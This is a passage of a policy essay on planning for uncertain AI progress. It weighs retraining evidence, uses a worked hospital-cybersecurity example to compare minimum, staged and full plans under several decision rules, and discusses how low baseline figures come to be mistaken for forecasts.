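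Retraining seems to become *more* valuable as AI advances, as the agreement argument requires. Whether it does enough in a plateau is another matter, because nobody was asked to forecast its effect under slow progress. The overall forecast can't fill the gap, since it mixes all three scenarios. If forecasts combined like averages, economists' probabilities would give:

overall effect = 0.386 × slow + 0.474 × moderate + 0.140 × rapid

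If retraining adds 0.5 points overall and 1 point under rapid progress, its effect under slow progress depends entirely on the effect assumed for the moderate scenario. A moderate effect of 0.5 points implies a slow-progress effect of about 0.3, while a moderate effect of 0.76 implies none. The calculation is rough because medians don't combine exactly like this, but it shows that the published forecasts are compatible with retraining having no effect in a plateau.

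The 71.8% support for retraining doesn't fill the gap either. The researchers asked about support without naming a scenario, so some economists may have backed retraining as protection against rapid progress. Support also had little to do with the forecasts. The job guarantee had the least support even though it had the largest expected effect on participation.

Past programmes offer more direct evidence about a world without fast AI. Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, analysed more than 23 million records from the main US programme for helping people back into work, covering 2017 to 2023. They scored each person's change in circumstances from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no change. Half the score came from wages and half from whether the new job involved less of the routine work that earlier waves of automation had tended to replace.

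The median score was 0.01. Among people with adequate records, 45% went back to the industry they had left and 27% to the same occupation. Most of the improvement came from higher wages, and some of that may have happened anyway, because people tend to join such programmes when their earnings are unusually low. The true results are probably worse, since the scores leave out everyone who didn't find work. But Jacobs and Canedy followed people for only a year after they left the programme, and a career change can take longer to show benefits.

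These results are better evidence about job-search help than about retraining, which only about 5% of participants received. People who trained did somewhat better, and those in apprenticeships did best. They may have been more employable to begin with, so the whole difference can't be attributed to training. Still, Jacobs and Canedy note that earlier research also favours programmes that involve employers. In 2023–24, apprenticeships made up 2% of the programme's training.

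The programme was also much cheaper than the one economists supported. It spent about $500 million a year on training vouchers for some 200,000 people, or $2,500 each, a tenth of what the proposed policy would offer for a single year. Supporters of the larger policy could reasonably say that the US has never tried it. But a ministry would then be relying on an untested programme, and the case for a minimum response should rest on stronger evidence.

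### Training people for work that AI then takes over

The strongest objection to retraining applies when AI keeps improving. In a freeze, planners can direct people towards jobs that AI does badly, though they still have to guess which jobs firms will reorganise. If AI is advancing, a course that looks sensible at the start may prepare someone for a job that has gone by the end. The benefit depends on three things:

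total benefit = people retrained × share who find lasting work × gain for each of them

Faster progress would probably increase the first number, because more people would need a new occupation, and reduce the second. The median economist evidently expects the increase to outweigh the reduction, since the forecast effect doubles. Some disagreed, doubting that people could retrain as fast as AI automated their work. One described a future in which "human skill levels cease to be the primary driver of output".

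A programme could easily miss this problem if it used Jacobs and Canedy's scoring, which counts a move from a routine job to a less routine one as a success, even if AI is more likely to take over the new job. They chose this measure because they were studying automation before 2023, when AI had barely begun to affect employment. A government that used it to choose courses today could retrain a warehouse worker as a junior analyst and record the result as protection from automation.

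A safer approach is to train people for work that economists expect to grow whether AI progress is slow or rapid. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, care and service jobs made up 46.3% of the labour force in 2025. Economists expected 47.5% in 2030 under slow progress and 50.0% under rapid progress, with personal care workers and health professionals among the occupations they most expected to grow. The general public instead expected the share to fall to 45.0% under rapid progress. Growth also wouldn't guarantee good jobs. Jacobs and Canedy cite an estimate that about 40% of participants in the existing US programme already end up in low-paid support roles, such as nursing assistant, with few prospects and a high risk of automation.

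A cautious planner could put apprenticeships in the minimum response, starting in health and care, where employers already need staff. The evidence doesn't yet support including the full $25,000-a-year programme. It might still be worth having as protection against rapid AI progress, but the ministry should then defend it on those grounds.

### Support that has to exist before the job losses

Sarma and colleagues accept that a government could wait until job losses show up in statistics before it starts paying displaced workers, but they argue that it should not wait to build the system that makes the payments. Finding the money for better unemployment insurance, expanding training programmes and creating benefits that people can keep when they change jobs would take "years of legislative and administrative work". A government that began this work after the losses became visible would leave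 people without help during the worst of them.

Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026) likewise calls for preparing institutions ahead of disruption. Sarma and colleagues add the political reason that voters may stop supporting investment in AI if they don't believe the government will help the people who lose out.

A minimum response can include this by separating building a system from using it. The expanded unemployment insurance in the survey includes simpler applications, automated checks and benefits that people can take to another state. These would help anyone who lost a job for any reason, and Goldman Sachs's estimate of 11,000 jobs lost to AI each month suggests some people would need them even in a plateau. Paying 75% of salary to millions of people is a much larger commitment. The government could pass the law now but start those payments only if job losses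 reached a stated level.

This works only if the disruption takes years. Sarma and colleagues warn that if AI automated a broad range of office work within months, retraining and help with changing jobs might not be enough, because comparable new jobs might not appear in time. A payment system would still be useful, but the government would have to change who qualified and how long payments lasted.

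### What the method leaves out

The plateau test rules out measures that do little in a plateau, including some that would matter enormously if AI advances quickly. Some of those take years to set up, so it may be too late to start them once the need is obvious.

One example is monitoring how far AI has taken over AI research. Sarma and colleagues consider this the most relevant early sign of a rapid advance and want developers to build standardised metrics for it now. In a freeze, there would be no rapid advance to detect. Monitoring would also take time to set up, because developers compete and may not want to publish figures that alarm regulators. They might need an agreement, perhaps arranged by a government, before sharing any figures.

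Changes to taxes and benefits can have the same profile. If AI made most people's labour much less valuable, governments that depend on taxing wages would need another source of revenue. Karger and colleagues note that existing institutions, with modest adjustments, may be adequate if progress is slow. A finance ministry planning for a plateau therefore has little reason to redesign the tax system, but it might not have time to do so if progress turns out to be rapid.

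According to Karger and colleagues, Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) instead organises policies by the severity of the scenario, from modest training grants to sovereign wealth funds and new kinds of tax. Such a list keeps the larger measures under consideration, but it doesn't identify which of them a government should start on before it knows the scenario.

That depends on two lengths of time:

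waiting is safe only if lead time ≤ warning time

Lead time runs from the decision to adopt a measure until it takes effect. Warning time runs from the first convincing evidence of fast progress until the government needs the measure. With six months' warning, a planner can safely postpone a public information campaign that takes two months, but not a tax reform that takes four years.

The hospital official faces the same problem, because the official could also rebuild hospital networks so that an intruder who gets into one system can't reach the others. Suppose the rebuild takes five years and costs far more than the fund for faster updates. Updates might prevent most of the same damage from today's attackers, so the fund would pass the plateau test and the rebuild would fail. But the rebuild might be the only measure that helps against attackers who can always find a way in. If the official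 waits for proof that such attackers exist, hospitals will be exposed to them for the five years the rebuild takes.

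## Deciding how far to plan beyond the minimum

The fund for faster security updates belongs in the hospital official's minimum response, but the five-year rebuild of hospital networks doesn't. To decide whether to pay for the rebuild anyway, the official also has to compare the options in scenarios where AI advances faster, and choose between them even though experts disagree about how likely each scenario is.

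### A worked example

Suppose the official has four options:

- take no action;
- adopt a minimum plan, which pays for faster updates and nothing else;
- adopt a staged plan, which also pays now to design the rebuild, train engineers and agree contracts, but starts building only if attackers' tools keep improving;
- adopt a full plan, which pays for the updates and starts rebuilding every network at once.

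The table gives total losses over ten years, in millions of pounds. All the figures are invented. Each total adds the cost of the plan to the damage from attacks that still succeed, and the brackets show the two amounts in that order.

| Option | Plateau | Continued progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 50 (0 + 50) | 130 (0 + 130) | 400 (0 + 400) |
| Minimum plan | 30 (10 + 20) | 90 (10 + 80) | 310 (10 + 300) |
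| Staged plan | 36 (18 + 18) | 63 (35 + 28) | 178 (48 + 130) |
| Full plan | 65 (55 + 10) | 80 (55 + 25) | 130 (55 + 75) |

The staged plan costs more when AI improves, because the building work then goes ahead. Hospitals still suffer more damage than under the full plan, because the work starts later.

The minimum plan dominates inaction because its losses are lower in all three futures, so people with different timelines can all agree to do at least this much. That agreement isn't a reason to stop there, because the minimum plan doesn't dominate either of the larger plans. Compared with the staged plan, its loss is 6 lower in the plateau but 27 higher under continued progress and 132 higher under rapid progress.

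The full plan doesn't dominate inaction either. In the plateau, it would lose the health service £65 million, which is £15 million more than doing nothing would.

### How likely the plateau would have to be

One way to choose is to weight each loss by the probability of the future in which it occurs:

expected loss = sum of (probability of each future × loss in that future)

The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey gave slow progress 38.6%, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%. If these stand in for the three futures in the example, the expected losses are:

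- minimum plan: 0.386 × 30 + 0.474 × 90 + 0.140 × 310 = about 97.6;
- staged plan: 0.386 × 36 + 0.474 × 63 + 0.140 × 178 = about 68.7;
- full plan: 0.386 × 65 + 0.474 × 80 + 0.140 × 130 = about 81.2.

The staged plan has the lowest expected loss. The probabilities fit the losses only roughly, because the economists forecast what AI could do in 2030 and the losses run for ten years. A true freeze is also less likely than slow progress, so 38.6% is probably too high for a plateau. Overestimating that probability favours the minimum plan, which still has the highest expected loss of the three.

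The obvious objection is that nobody knows these probabilities. The official can respond by working out how wrong they would have to be to change the decision. If *p*, *q* and *r* are the probabilities of the plateau, continued progress and rapid progress, the minimum plan beats the staged plan only when:

6*p* > 27*q* + 132*r*

If the only alternative to a plateau is continued progress, *p* has to exceed 27 ÷ 33, or about 82%. If the only alternative is rapid progress, *p* has to exceed 132 ÷ 138, or about 96%. If the remaining probability is split between the two in the economists' proportions, the break-even is about 89%.

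Few people put the chance of a plateau as high as 82%. A quarter of the economists gave slow progress 60% or more. The official doesn't have to find out whether the right figure is 20%, 40% or 60%, because the staged plan beats the minimum plan at all three.

Suppose one adviser expects slow progress and gives the three futures 60%, 38% and 2%. Another expects fast progress and gives them 10%, 30% and 60%. Their expected losses would be:

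| Adviser | Minimum plan | Staged plan | Full plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects slow progress | 58.4 | 49.1 | 72.0 |
| Expects fast progress | 216.0 | 129.3 | 108.5 |

Both advisers prefer the staged plan to the minimum plan. The decision theory paper *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls this kind of choice "objectively rational" because the chosen option does at least as well as the alternative under every set of probabilities that anyone in the discussion considers credible.

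The advisers still disagree about the full plan. It beats the staged plan only if the probability of rapid progress exceeds a threshold, which ranges from about 26% if the remaining probability is all on continued progress to 38% if it is all on a plateau. The average economist and the average AI expert in the survey gave estimates well below that range. Lifland and colleagues' estimates are probably above it, although their forecasts don't describe quite the same event as rapid progress in the survey. So the advisers can stop arguing about the exact odds of a plateau and concentrate on whether the probability of rapid progress is closer to 15% or 40%.

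The official shouldn't wait for them to settle even that. With the economists' probabilities, someone who knew in advance which future would occur, and always chose the best plan for it, would have an expected loss of £59.6 million. Perfect foresight would therefore reduce the expected loss by only about £9 million compared with the staged plan, and real forecasts would reduce it by less.

The costs deserve more scrutiny than the probabilities. The break-even is high because the staged plan costs so little extra in a plateau. If the staged plan ran £10 million over budget in every future, it would do £16 million worse than the minimum plan in a plateau and only £17 million better under continued progress. The lower break-even would fall from 82% to about 52%, giving some of the economists who expect slow progress good reason to prefer the minimum plan. With an overrun of £29 million, the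 two plans would have about the same expected loss even at the economists' average probabilities. A cheaper rebuild would help the full plan, which would narrowly beat the staged plan if it cost £42 million rather than £55 million.

### Choosing without agreed odds

Some planners would rather not average over probabilities they can't defend. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such planners, and the rules don't all lead to the same plan.

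The most cautious rule is to choose the plan with the smallest worst loss. Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) helped to establish this approach. Every plan does worst under rapid progress, where the minimum plan loses 310, the staged plan 178 and the full plan 130, so the rule selects the full plan. Its weakness is that it counts only each plan's worst loss. A plan that lost 177 in every future would rank above the staged plan, even though the staged plan loses only 36 in the plateau and 63 under continued progress.

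Minimax regret takes the cost of preparing for the wrong future into account. Regret is the gap between the chosen plan and the best plan for the future that occurs, and the rule is to choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest. Economists usually trace it to the statistician Leonard Savage's *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951). In the example, the regrets are:

| Plan | Plateau | Continued progress | Rapid progress | Largest regret |
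|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum plan | 0 | 27 | 180 | 180 |
| Staged plan | 6 | 0 | 48 | 48 |
| Full plan | 35 | 17 | 0 | 35 |

The full plan wins again, though by much less. The main objection to this rule is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose a security firm offers to take over all hospital security. It can block nearly everything that today's tools can do but would fail badly against better ones, so the losses would be 10 in the plateau, 150 under continued progress and 420 under rapid progress. Its largest regret would be 290, so nobody would choose it. But it lowers the best result in the plateau from 30 to 10, which raises the full plan's largest regret from 35 to 55. The staged plan's largest regret stays at 48, so it now wins, even though neither plan has changed. An official could therefore get the result they prefer by choosing which options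 to include.

Savage later turned against rules of this kind, including minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of a rival school of statistics in the 1972 edition of *Foundations of Statistics*. Savage also thought that studying which options remain after removing the dominated ones leads almost inevitably to personal probabilities. The example shows why someone might think so, since each of the three plans is the best choice for some set of probabilities, and anyone who picks one is acting as if certain odds were true. A ministry that funds only the minimum plan is acting as if a plateau were at least 82% likely, which it might not be willing to say in public.

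A compromise is to use a range of probabilities instead of a single set. Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989) describes a person who considers several sets of probabilities credible and judges each option by its expected result under the least favourable one. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that people will choose in this way if their preferences meet certain conditions, one of which is a dislike of unknown odds. For the official, the rule is:

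choose the plan whose highest expected loss, under any credible set of probabilities, is lowest

Suppose the official accepts the average probabilities of all four groups in the survey by Karger and colleagues. The public's probabilities give the highest expected loss for every plan, about 105 for the minimum plan, 73 for the staged plan and 83 for the full plan, so the official chooses the staged plan. If the official also accepts the odds of the adviser who expects fast progress, the highest expected losses rise to 216, 129 and 109, and this one person's forecast changes the choice to the full plan. Under this rule, people have to agree on which probabilities are credible instead of which are right, and those with different timelines may find that just as hard.

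Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, starts with a plan rather than probabilities. Analysts test the plan against hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, find the conditions under which it fails, then try to fix the plan. Planners use the method well outside AI. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) cites a study by Mangin, Bluck and colleagues that applied it to British state support for nuclear power.

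The official can do a small version of this by hand. The staged plan assumes that someone notices rapid progress soon enough for the building work to help. If the warning came too late, hospitals would have paid £18 million for updates and preparation and would still suffer almost as much damage as under the minimum plan, perhaps £298 million, for a total loss of £316 million. If the warning always came too late under rapid progress, the staged plan's expected loss would rise to £88 million, above the full plan's £81 million. The staged plan would still have the lower expected loss if the warning came in time in just over a third of cases. The official could then change the plan to rebuild the most exposed hospitals immediately, and test the new version.

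The method is good at finding weaknesses, but someone has to decide which ones to accept, what counts as failure, and which futures to include. Convergence Analysis points out that an ideal strategy would work in every scenario, but most will work in some and fail in others, so planners still have to judge which scenarios are more likely.

The choice between these rules depends partly on how large a loss the health service could survive. Expected loss counts every million pounds of damage equally. That is more reasonable for a government that can borrow to cover a bad year than for a small hospital group that would have to close wards. Such a group has good reason to pay extra to avoid the largest losses.

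### Whether preparing too much is cheaper than preparing too little

People who want governments to go well beyond the minimum often argue that too little preparation could be disastrous, while too much would only waste some money. Sarma and colleagues give the arguments on both sides. If transformative AI arrived in the early 2030s and governments weren't ready, companies might release dangerous systems without safeguards and regulators might respond chaotically. If it didn't arrive until 2050, governments that had prepared early would have acquired expertise and testing facilities sooner than necessary, but could still use them.

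MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar case in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They expect that AI able to do research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. They think this is more likely than not to happen this century and may well begin within a decade. They accept that progress could slow and leave AI no more important than the internet. But they argue that much of the preparation would do little harm if it proved unnecessary, and that a government that waits for certainty will act too late.

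One of their examples is an if–then commitment, in which a developer or government agrees now on safeguards that take effect only if tests reveal a dangerous ability. Until then, the main expense is designing and running the tests. This resembles a staged plan with a very small first stage. Under the full plan, by contrast, the hospitals would have paid for new networks whether or not they needed them.

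In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) go further, arguing that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost without limit on the ability to regulate well later, through expert staff, flexible legal powers and better information about AI systems. They acknowledge that these policies would be mostly redundant if AI plateaued. But they think the spending would be justified even if it had a 95% chance of being wasted, because the transition to transformative AI could matter as much as the Industrial Revolution.

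If a measure has a 5% chance of helping, its benefit has to be at least 20 times its cost. That may well be true of a few dozen experts who could prevent a national catastrophe. For the hospital rebuild, the full plan costs £45 million more than the minimum plan, so with a 5% chance of being needed, it would have to prevent at least £900 million more damage. In the example, it prevents only £225 million more under rapid progress. The extra spending is therefore justified only if the full plan is more than 5% likely to be needed or also has benefits in other futures.

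Sarma and colleagues make much the same criticism of the lopsided-costs argument in general, which can justify almost any amount of precaution because someone can always point to a possible catastrophe. They also warn that the costs of preparing too much are easy to miss:

- money for speculative threats is not available for existing problems;
- large companies can afford to comply with complicated rules more easily than start-ups can;
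- barriers to open-source development could leave a few large developers with more power;
- restrictions on AI could also weaken the tools that defenders already use;
- researchers may abandon useful projects, and nobody can count discoveries that were never made.

Governments have made such mistakes before. Winter and Bullock cite a 1992 US law on home audio recording that personal computers made largely obsolete almost as soon as it passed. They add that rules tend to be hard to undo once a government commits to them. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, an essay by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes past restrictions on encryption software. The US government limited exports, proposed giving itself a way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer. Courts and the executive branch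 later reversed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. If the restrictions had lasted, they would have weakened the security they were meant to protect.

Kapoor and Narayanan also worry that one precaution will lead to stricter ones. If the aim is to keep dangerous AI out of circulation, export controls on chips won't be enough, because open-weight models follow the best closed ones within months. Governments would also have to restrict open models, then license new ones, and perhaps control what researchers may publish. A comparison of plans that counts only public spending and damage from attacks leaves out this loss of freedom.

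The worked example leaves out a simpler cost, because it counts each pound that a hospital spends on security as a loss of one pound. If the same money would have bought treatment worth £1.50 to patients, the official should multiply all the spending by 1.5:

| Plan | Plateau | Continued progress | Rapid progress | Expected loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum plan | 35 | 95 | 315 | 102.6 | 157.5 |
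| Staged plan | 45 | 80.5 | 202 | 83.8 | 44.5 |
| Full plan | 92.5 | 107.5 | 157.5 | 108.7 | 57.5 |

The staged plan still has the lowest expected loss, but the full plan now does worse than the minimum plan. Minimax regret now favours the staged plan instead of the full plan, and only the worst-loss rule still favours the full plan. The break-even probabilities for the minimum plan also fall, from 82–96% to 59–92%. An economist who gave slow progress a 60% probability and rapid progress almost none could now reasonably choose the minimum plan. The case for going beyond the minimum therefore depends on what else the money could do. A hospital with long waiting lists may have better uses for it than a finance ministry assumes.

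Sarma and colleagues favour robust measures and would decide the rest policy by policy. Security policy should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared by a dangerous ability would be much worse than building testing facilities too early. Policies on jobs can wait for signs in the labour market, as long as the payment systems are ready. On this view, the hospital official has more reason to exceed the minimum than a colleague in charge of retraining.

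The full plan halves the damage in the plateau from £20 million to £10 million, which in a sense supports the claim that tools for hard futures often work in easier ones. But it costs £45 million extra to prevent that £10 million, so a tool can work well in an easy future and still be a poor purchase. The claim is more persuasive when the same people or equipment can do different jobs. For example, engineers who can redesign a hospital network can also install updates faster.

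### What to do with the extra money

Planners who agree to exceed the minimum may still have different priorities. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) want resilience to become central. They define it as society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, and call it the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but they think the speed at which people and organisations change will determine how fast AI transforms society.

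They also want governments to reform institutions instead of treating them as fixed. For example, sceptics point out that AI may speed up drug discovery without speeding up cures, because clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues accept this but ask how regulators could make trials faster. The hospital official could ask similar questions about security updates. If hospitals take months to install them because each needs a new safety certificate, changing the certification rules might do as much good as the fund, for less money and at any pace of AI progress.

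In their essay on government intervention, Kapoor and Narayanan name hospitals among the places that would be at real risk if AI upset the balance between attackers and defenders. They recommend using AI to test hospitals' defences, and paying security experts who find and report flaws. They are encouraged by the history of automated tools that search software for flaws. These tools have been far better than unaided humans for years and are free to anyone, yet they mainly helped defenders, who have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that earlier transitions were painful, and that teenagers could once bring down major shopping websites.

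Jackson, a RAND researcher, also favours resilience. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) argues that damaging AI incidents may become a permanent feature of economies that rely on AI, so a country that wants to compete in AI should make resilience and risk management core parts of its strategy.

The evidence for resilience is limited. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts as "uneven and largely untested", and says it is uncertain whether AI will help defenders more than attackers. Past success against ordinary hackers is weak evidence that defences would hold against attackers who can find every flaw in a network. Kapoor and Narayanan add that resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, and they think the US federal government is bad at all of this. Restricting a few AI companies looks easier because the president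 can do it alone.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think the important question is which preparations can wait, because some early work loses its value as AI improves. If AI will soon find new drugs much faster, paying people to search for them by hand today will help only until then. The same could be true of hospital software. If AI could rewrite a hospital's old programs cheaply in 2029, a ministry that paid people to do it in 2027 would have wasted much of its money, even though it was right to expect better attackers.

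Other work can't wait, because better AI wouldn't speed it up much. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention training people, appointing leaders and negotiating treaties. Some opportunities also disappear. The US and China might agree today that whoever develops superintelligence first will share the benefits, since neither knows who will win and a guaranteed 20% share is safer than a 20% chance of everything. Once one country had won, it would have little reason to sign.

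Their distinction fits the staged plan well. The official should train engineers and negotiate contracts now, because these steps take time no matter what AI can do. Programming that AI may soon do more cheaply can wait, as long as hospitals can tolerate the flaws until then. But MacAskill and Moorhouse worry mainly about much larger problems, such as AI-enabled coups and new weapons. Their case for early action is weaker where the worst outcome is damaging but recoverable.

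*AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, asks for far more than any of the plans in the example. It recommends an international deal to delay superintelligence until 2040, with all AI research made public so that countries can check on each other. In its scenario, the US and China reach the deal in 2029. The project's forecasters think companies will probably build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years, and that the race to do so could end in human extinction or a global dictatorship. They want governments to act soon because nobody knows how much time is left.

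If AI plateaued, such a deal would have little to delay, even though governments had spent years negotiating it and companies had given up their trade secrets. The forecasters could reply that these losses are small compared with the risk of extinction, and given their probabilities, they would be. Someone who considers extinction very unlikely would need other reasons to support the deal. The hospital example can't settle this disagreement, because a country could recover from every loss in it.

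In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project recommends testing a policy by writing a detailed story in which it succeeds. This can expose a plan that works only if AI plateaus, such as retraining office workers for jobs that AI would take over if it kept improving. The paper acknowledges that a vivid story can make its writer too confident in one future, so it says policies should also work in many other plausible futures.

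They found a gap in their plan this way. In their story, the US and China agreed to pause development before AI could outperform the best human programmers, but neither country could have checked that the other was complying, because much of the technology for doing so didn't exist. Earlier in the story, they added an urgent programme to develop it. A government that doubts their timelines could still fund some of that research now, just as the hospital official would pay for designs and engineers before deciding whether to rebuild.

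## Stating the baseline so that it is not taken for the forecast

Suppose the hospital official chooses the staged plan and writes it up for ministers. The document gives a floor of 100 successful attacks in 2030 (the invented figure from earlier) and describes several futures in which hospitals suffer more. Six months later, another department cites it as predicting 100 attacks. That department has quoted the number correctly, but it is now planning for the mildest credible future as if it were the expected one.

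### How a floor turns into a forecast

*Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, by Wynne and Derr of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, charts possible paths for US output per person up to 2050. In one extreme path AI ends scarcity, and in another it ends humanity. Wynne and Derr write that "a more reasonable scenario might be" that AI adds 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade. They state that this is at the low end of a Goldman Sachs range that runs up to 3.0 points, with a median of 1.5. Over ten years, an extra 0.3 points a year makes an economy about 3% more productive than it would otherwise be, while an extra 1.5 points makes it about 16% more productive.

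Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures* changed "might be" to the "most plausible" future and told readers planning their savings that this future was "the most likely one". The article said the figure was the floor of Goldman's range but later described it as the optimistic end. The mistake was easy to make because Wynne and Derr used the word "reasonable", which already sounds like an expectation, and their chart had no line for Goldman's median. The figure also wasn't the lowest estimate, since Acemoglu's is far lower, at about 0.07 points a year.

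This kind of confusion is harder to undo once it is built into a budget. Britain entered the 2009 swine flu pandemic with a plan for a much deadlier virus. *The 2009 influenza pandemic* (Hine, 2010), the official review of the response, reports that several people said it was difficult to switch to a more proportionate plan, even as the virus turned out to be mild for most people. A minimum-impact baseline could be just as hard to move away from if events turn out worse than it assumes. Once hospitals have hired staff and signed contracts to cope with 100 attacks, managers will measure progress against 100, and nobody will be responsible for preparing for worse outcomes.

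Qualifying words also get lost. According to The Independent's *A little knowledge*, the Department of Health gave a worst case of "up to 65,000 deaths" early in the swine flu pandemic and cut it to 1,000 that autumn. Hine counted 457 deaths by 18 March 2010. Pennington notes in *The Swine Flu Review* that worst-case planning assumptions had reached the public labelled as predictions. People may prepare too much if "up to" is dropped, or too little if "at least" is dropped.

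### Anchoring

Even a reader who sees the words "at least" may expect an outcome too close to the number that follows them. Psychologists call this anchoring. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes the best-known experiment. People watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

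A figure in a government report is more like the asking prices in Northcraft and Neale's *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate* (1987) than like a random number on a wheel. Estate agents toured a house and received a thick packet of information that was identical for everyone except for the asking price. Agents who saw a price of $65,900 valued the house at about $68,000 on average, and those who saw $83,900 valued it at about $75,000. Their valuations moved by about 41% of the difference in asking price. For business students with no experience of selling houses, the figure was 48%, so expertise reduced the effect only a little.

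These experiments are good evidence that a prominent number can influence professionals who have plenty of other information, but weaker evidence about the size of the effect in government, where several people read a document over weeks and argue about it. People can also reasonably move their estimates some way towards a floor, because a floor, unlike a spin of a wheel, contains information about the answer. The experiments also measured estimates rather than spending. A minister might correctly expect 300 attacks and still fund protection against 100 because that is the only costed option.

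### Whether to put the floor first

The best reason to open with the minimum-impact baseline is that even sceptics can accept it. Flood planners value this kind of credibility. In training notes for its project teams, the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, which builds flood defences, explains that projects very sensitive to sea level often have the highest benefit-cost ratio if the sea rises fast. Teams want to report that ratio, but they worry that the White House budget office will accuse them of cherry-picking. It helps if they can show that they would have chosen the same project at any rate of rise, which the Corps finds is usually true.

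The hospital official can say the same about faster updates, but not about preparing for the rebuild, which doesn't pay off in a plateau. A document that gave only the plateau baseline would therefore persuade readers to agree to the updates, but it would also lead them to reject preparing for the rebuild without debating it.

The warning from Sarma and colleagues about "comfortable, seemingly probable futures" applies here. A plateau is comfortable because it lets a government keep most of its existing institutions. Whether it seems probable depends largely on how the planner presents it. Sarma and colleagues also point out that forecasts can change what happens. Moore's Law began as an observation about computer chips and became a target that the industry planned around, while pessimistic forecasts of AI progress may lead to complacency. A published floor could also change what happens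 if departments treated it as the level they were supposed to prepare for.

Other writers on planning share the concern. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) advises policymakers not to anchor on specific scenarios, though it also warns against exotic or emotionally fraught ones. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) recommends that national security leaders prepare to adapt their plans to disruptive events this decade, whether or not they are optimistic about AI.

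The official can open a request for money with the floor, because the measures have to be worth their cost even at that level of impact. When describing what hospitals may face, the official should give the whole range first, so that the lowest number never appears alone.

### The low curve in flood planning

U.S. Army Corps of Engineers (2013) guidance stops planners from using a low scenario alone by requiring every sea-level study to include a low, an intermediate and a high curve. The low curve extends the historical rate at a local tide gauge, preferably one with at least 40 years of data. The University of Florida GeoPlan Center puts the global rate at about 1.7 millimetres a year, or 0.2 metres by 2100. The high curve reaches 1.5 metres. The Corps adopted several scenarios because nobody could give credible probabilities for sea-level rise, and AI timelines have the same problem. The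 regulation that replaced the original guidance was still in use in January 2026, when the Corps referred planners to it in *Incorporating Resilience to Nonstationary Hydrometeorological Conditions in USACE Civil Works Studies* (2026).

The low and high curves mark the edges of the plausible range, and according to the training notes, none of the three curves will happen. The intermediate curve is "just provided as a guide", yet teams typically design for it and then test the design against the other two. Even when an agency explains that a curve is not a forecast, its staff tend to plan around one curve. The requirement to test against the others limits the harm from doing so.

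The low curve has not been a strict lower bound. When the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers wrote the notes, average sea level at San Francisco had been below it since the early 1990s. At Panama City Beach in Florida, the sea was above the *high* curve. In the notes, the Corps tells San Francisco teams not to switch to the low curve on this evidence, because sea level rises unevenly and the curves differ by only inches in the near term. For the same reason, the readings are weak evidence of which curve will be closest in 2100. They also don't show whether the three-curve rule has led to better flood defences.

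An AI planner would also benefit from the Corps's habit of asking when the sea will reach a height that matters, rather than how high it will be in a given year. At San Francisco, the curves put the date for one critical height anywhere from 2013 to 2040. A hospital plan could similarly give the earliest and latest dates by which attackers might be able to get past updated software. Seeing two dates makes the reader less likely to mistake the slow case for the forecast. But the Corps is sure that the sea will rise eventually, whereas in a freeze attackers' tools might never reach that level, so the official would have to write "2028 at the earliest, and possibly never".

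### The reasonable worst case in national risk planning

In Britain's National Risk Register, officials describe a reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk, rather than a minimum-impact one. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines this as the worst plausible version of the risk once highly unlikely extremes have been excluded. It is meant to show emergency planners what they might have to cope with. The Cabinet Office explained in an earlier edition that the scenarios are "not a prediction of what is most likely to happen".

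The register covers cyberattacks, and the guide notes that AI makes them faster and easier to launch. It treats AI itself as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term challenge rather than a sudden emergency, and officials assess chronic risks separately. A hospital could therefore receive a worst case for cyberattacks from one department and a minimum-impact baseline for AI from another. Unless both are labelled, managers may assume the departments disagree.

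The pandemic scenarios have been tested hardest. The worst case for influenza before 2009 was 750,000 additional deaths, more than 1,600 times the number who died of swine flu. Hine still judged the response proportionate and effective overall, and the preparations good value. In her review, she recommended that ministers choose consciously between funding a response to the worst case and planning for the likeliest outcome while watching events closely. She also argued that a published worst case shouldn't imply that the country could handle more deaths than it was equipped for. According to Straight Statistics' *Dame Deirdre’s still-unanswered questions on swine flu*, Hine also wanted the government to rework the term "reasonable worst case", but the 2026 guide still uses it.

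The UK government's 2019 risk assessment put worst-case deaths at 820,000 for pandemic influenza but just 200 for a new infectious disease, a figure officials based on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* concluded that the second scenario had given the impression that a disease other than influenza would not spread well enough to cause a pandemic. Although officials had labelled 200 a worst case rather than a minimum, it shows how a low official number can discourage people from preparing for anything larger.

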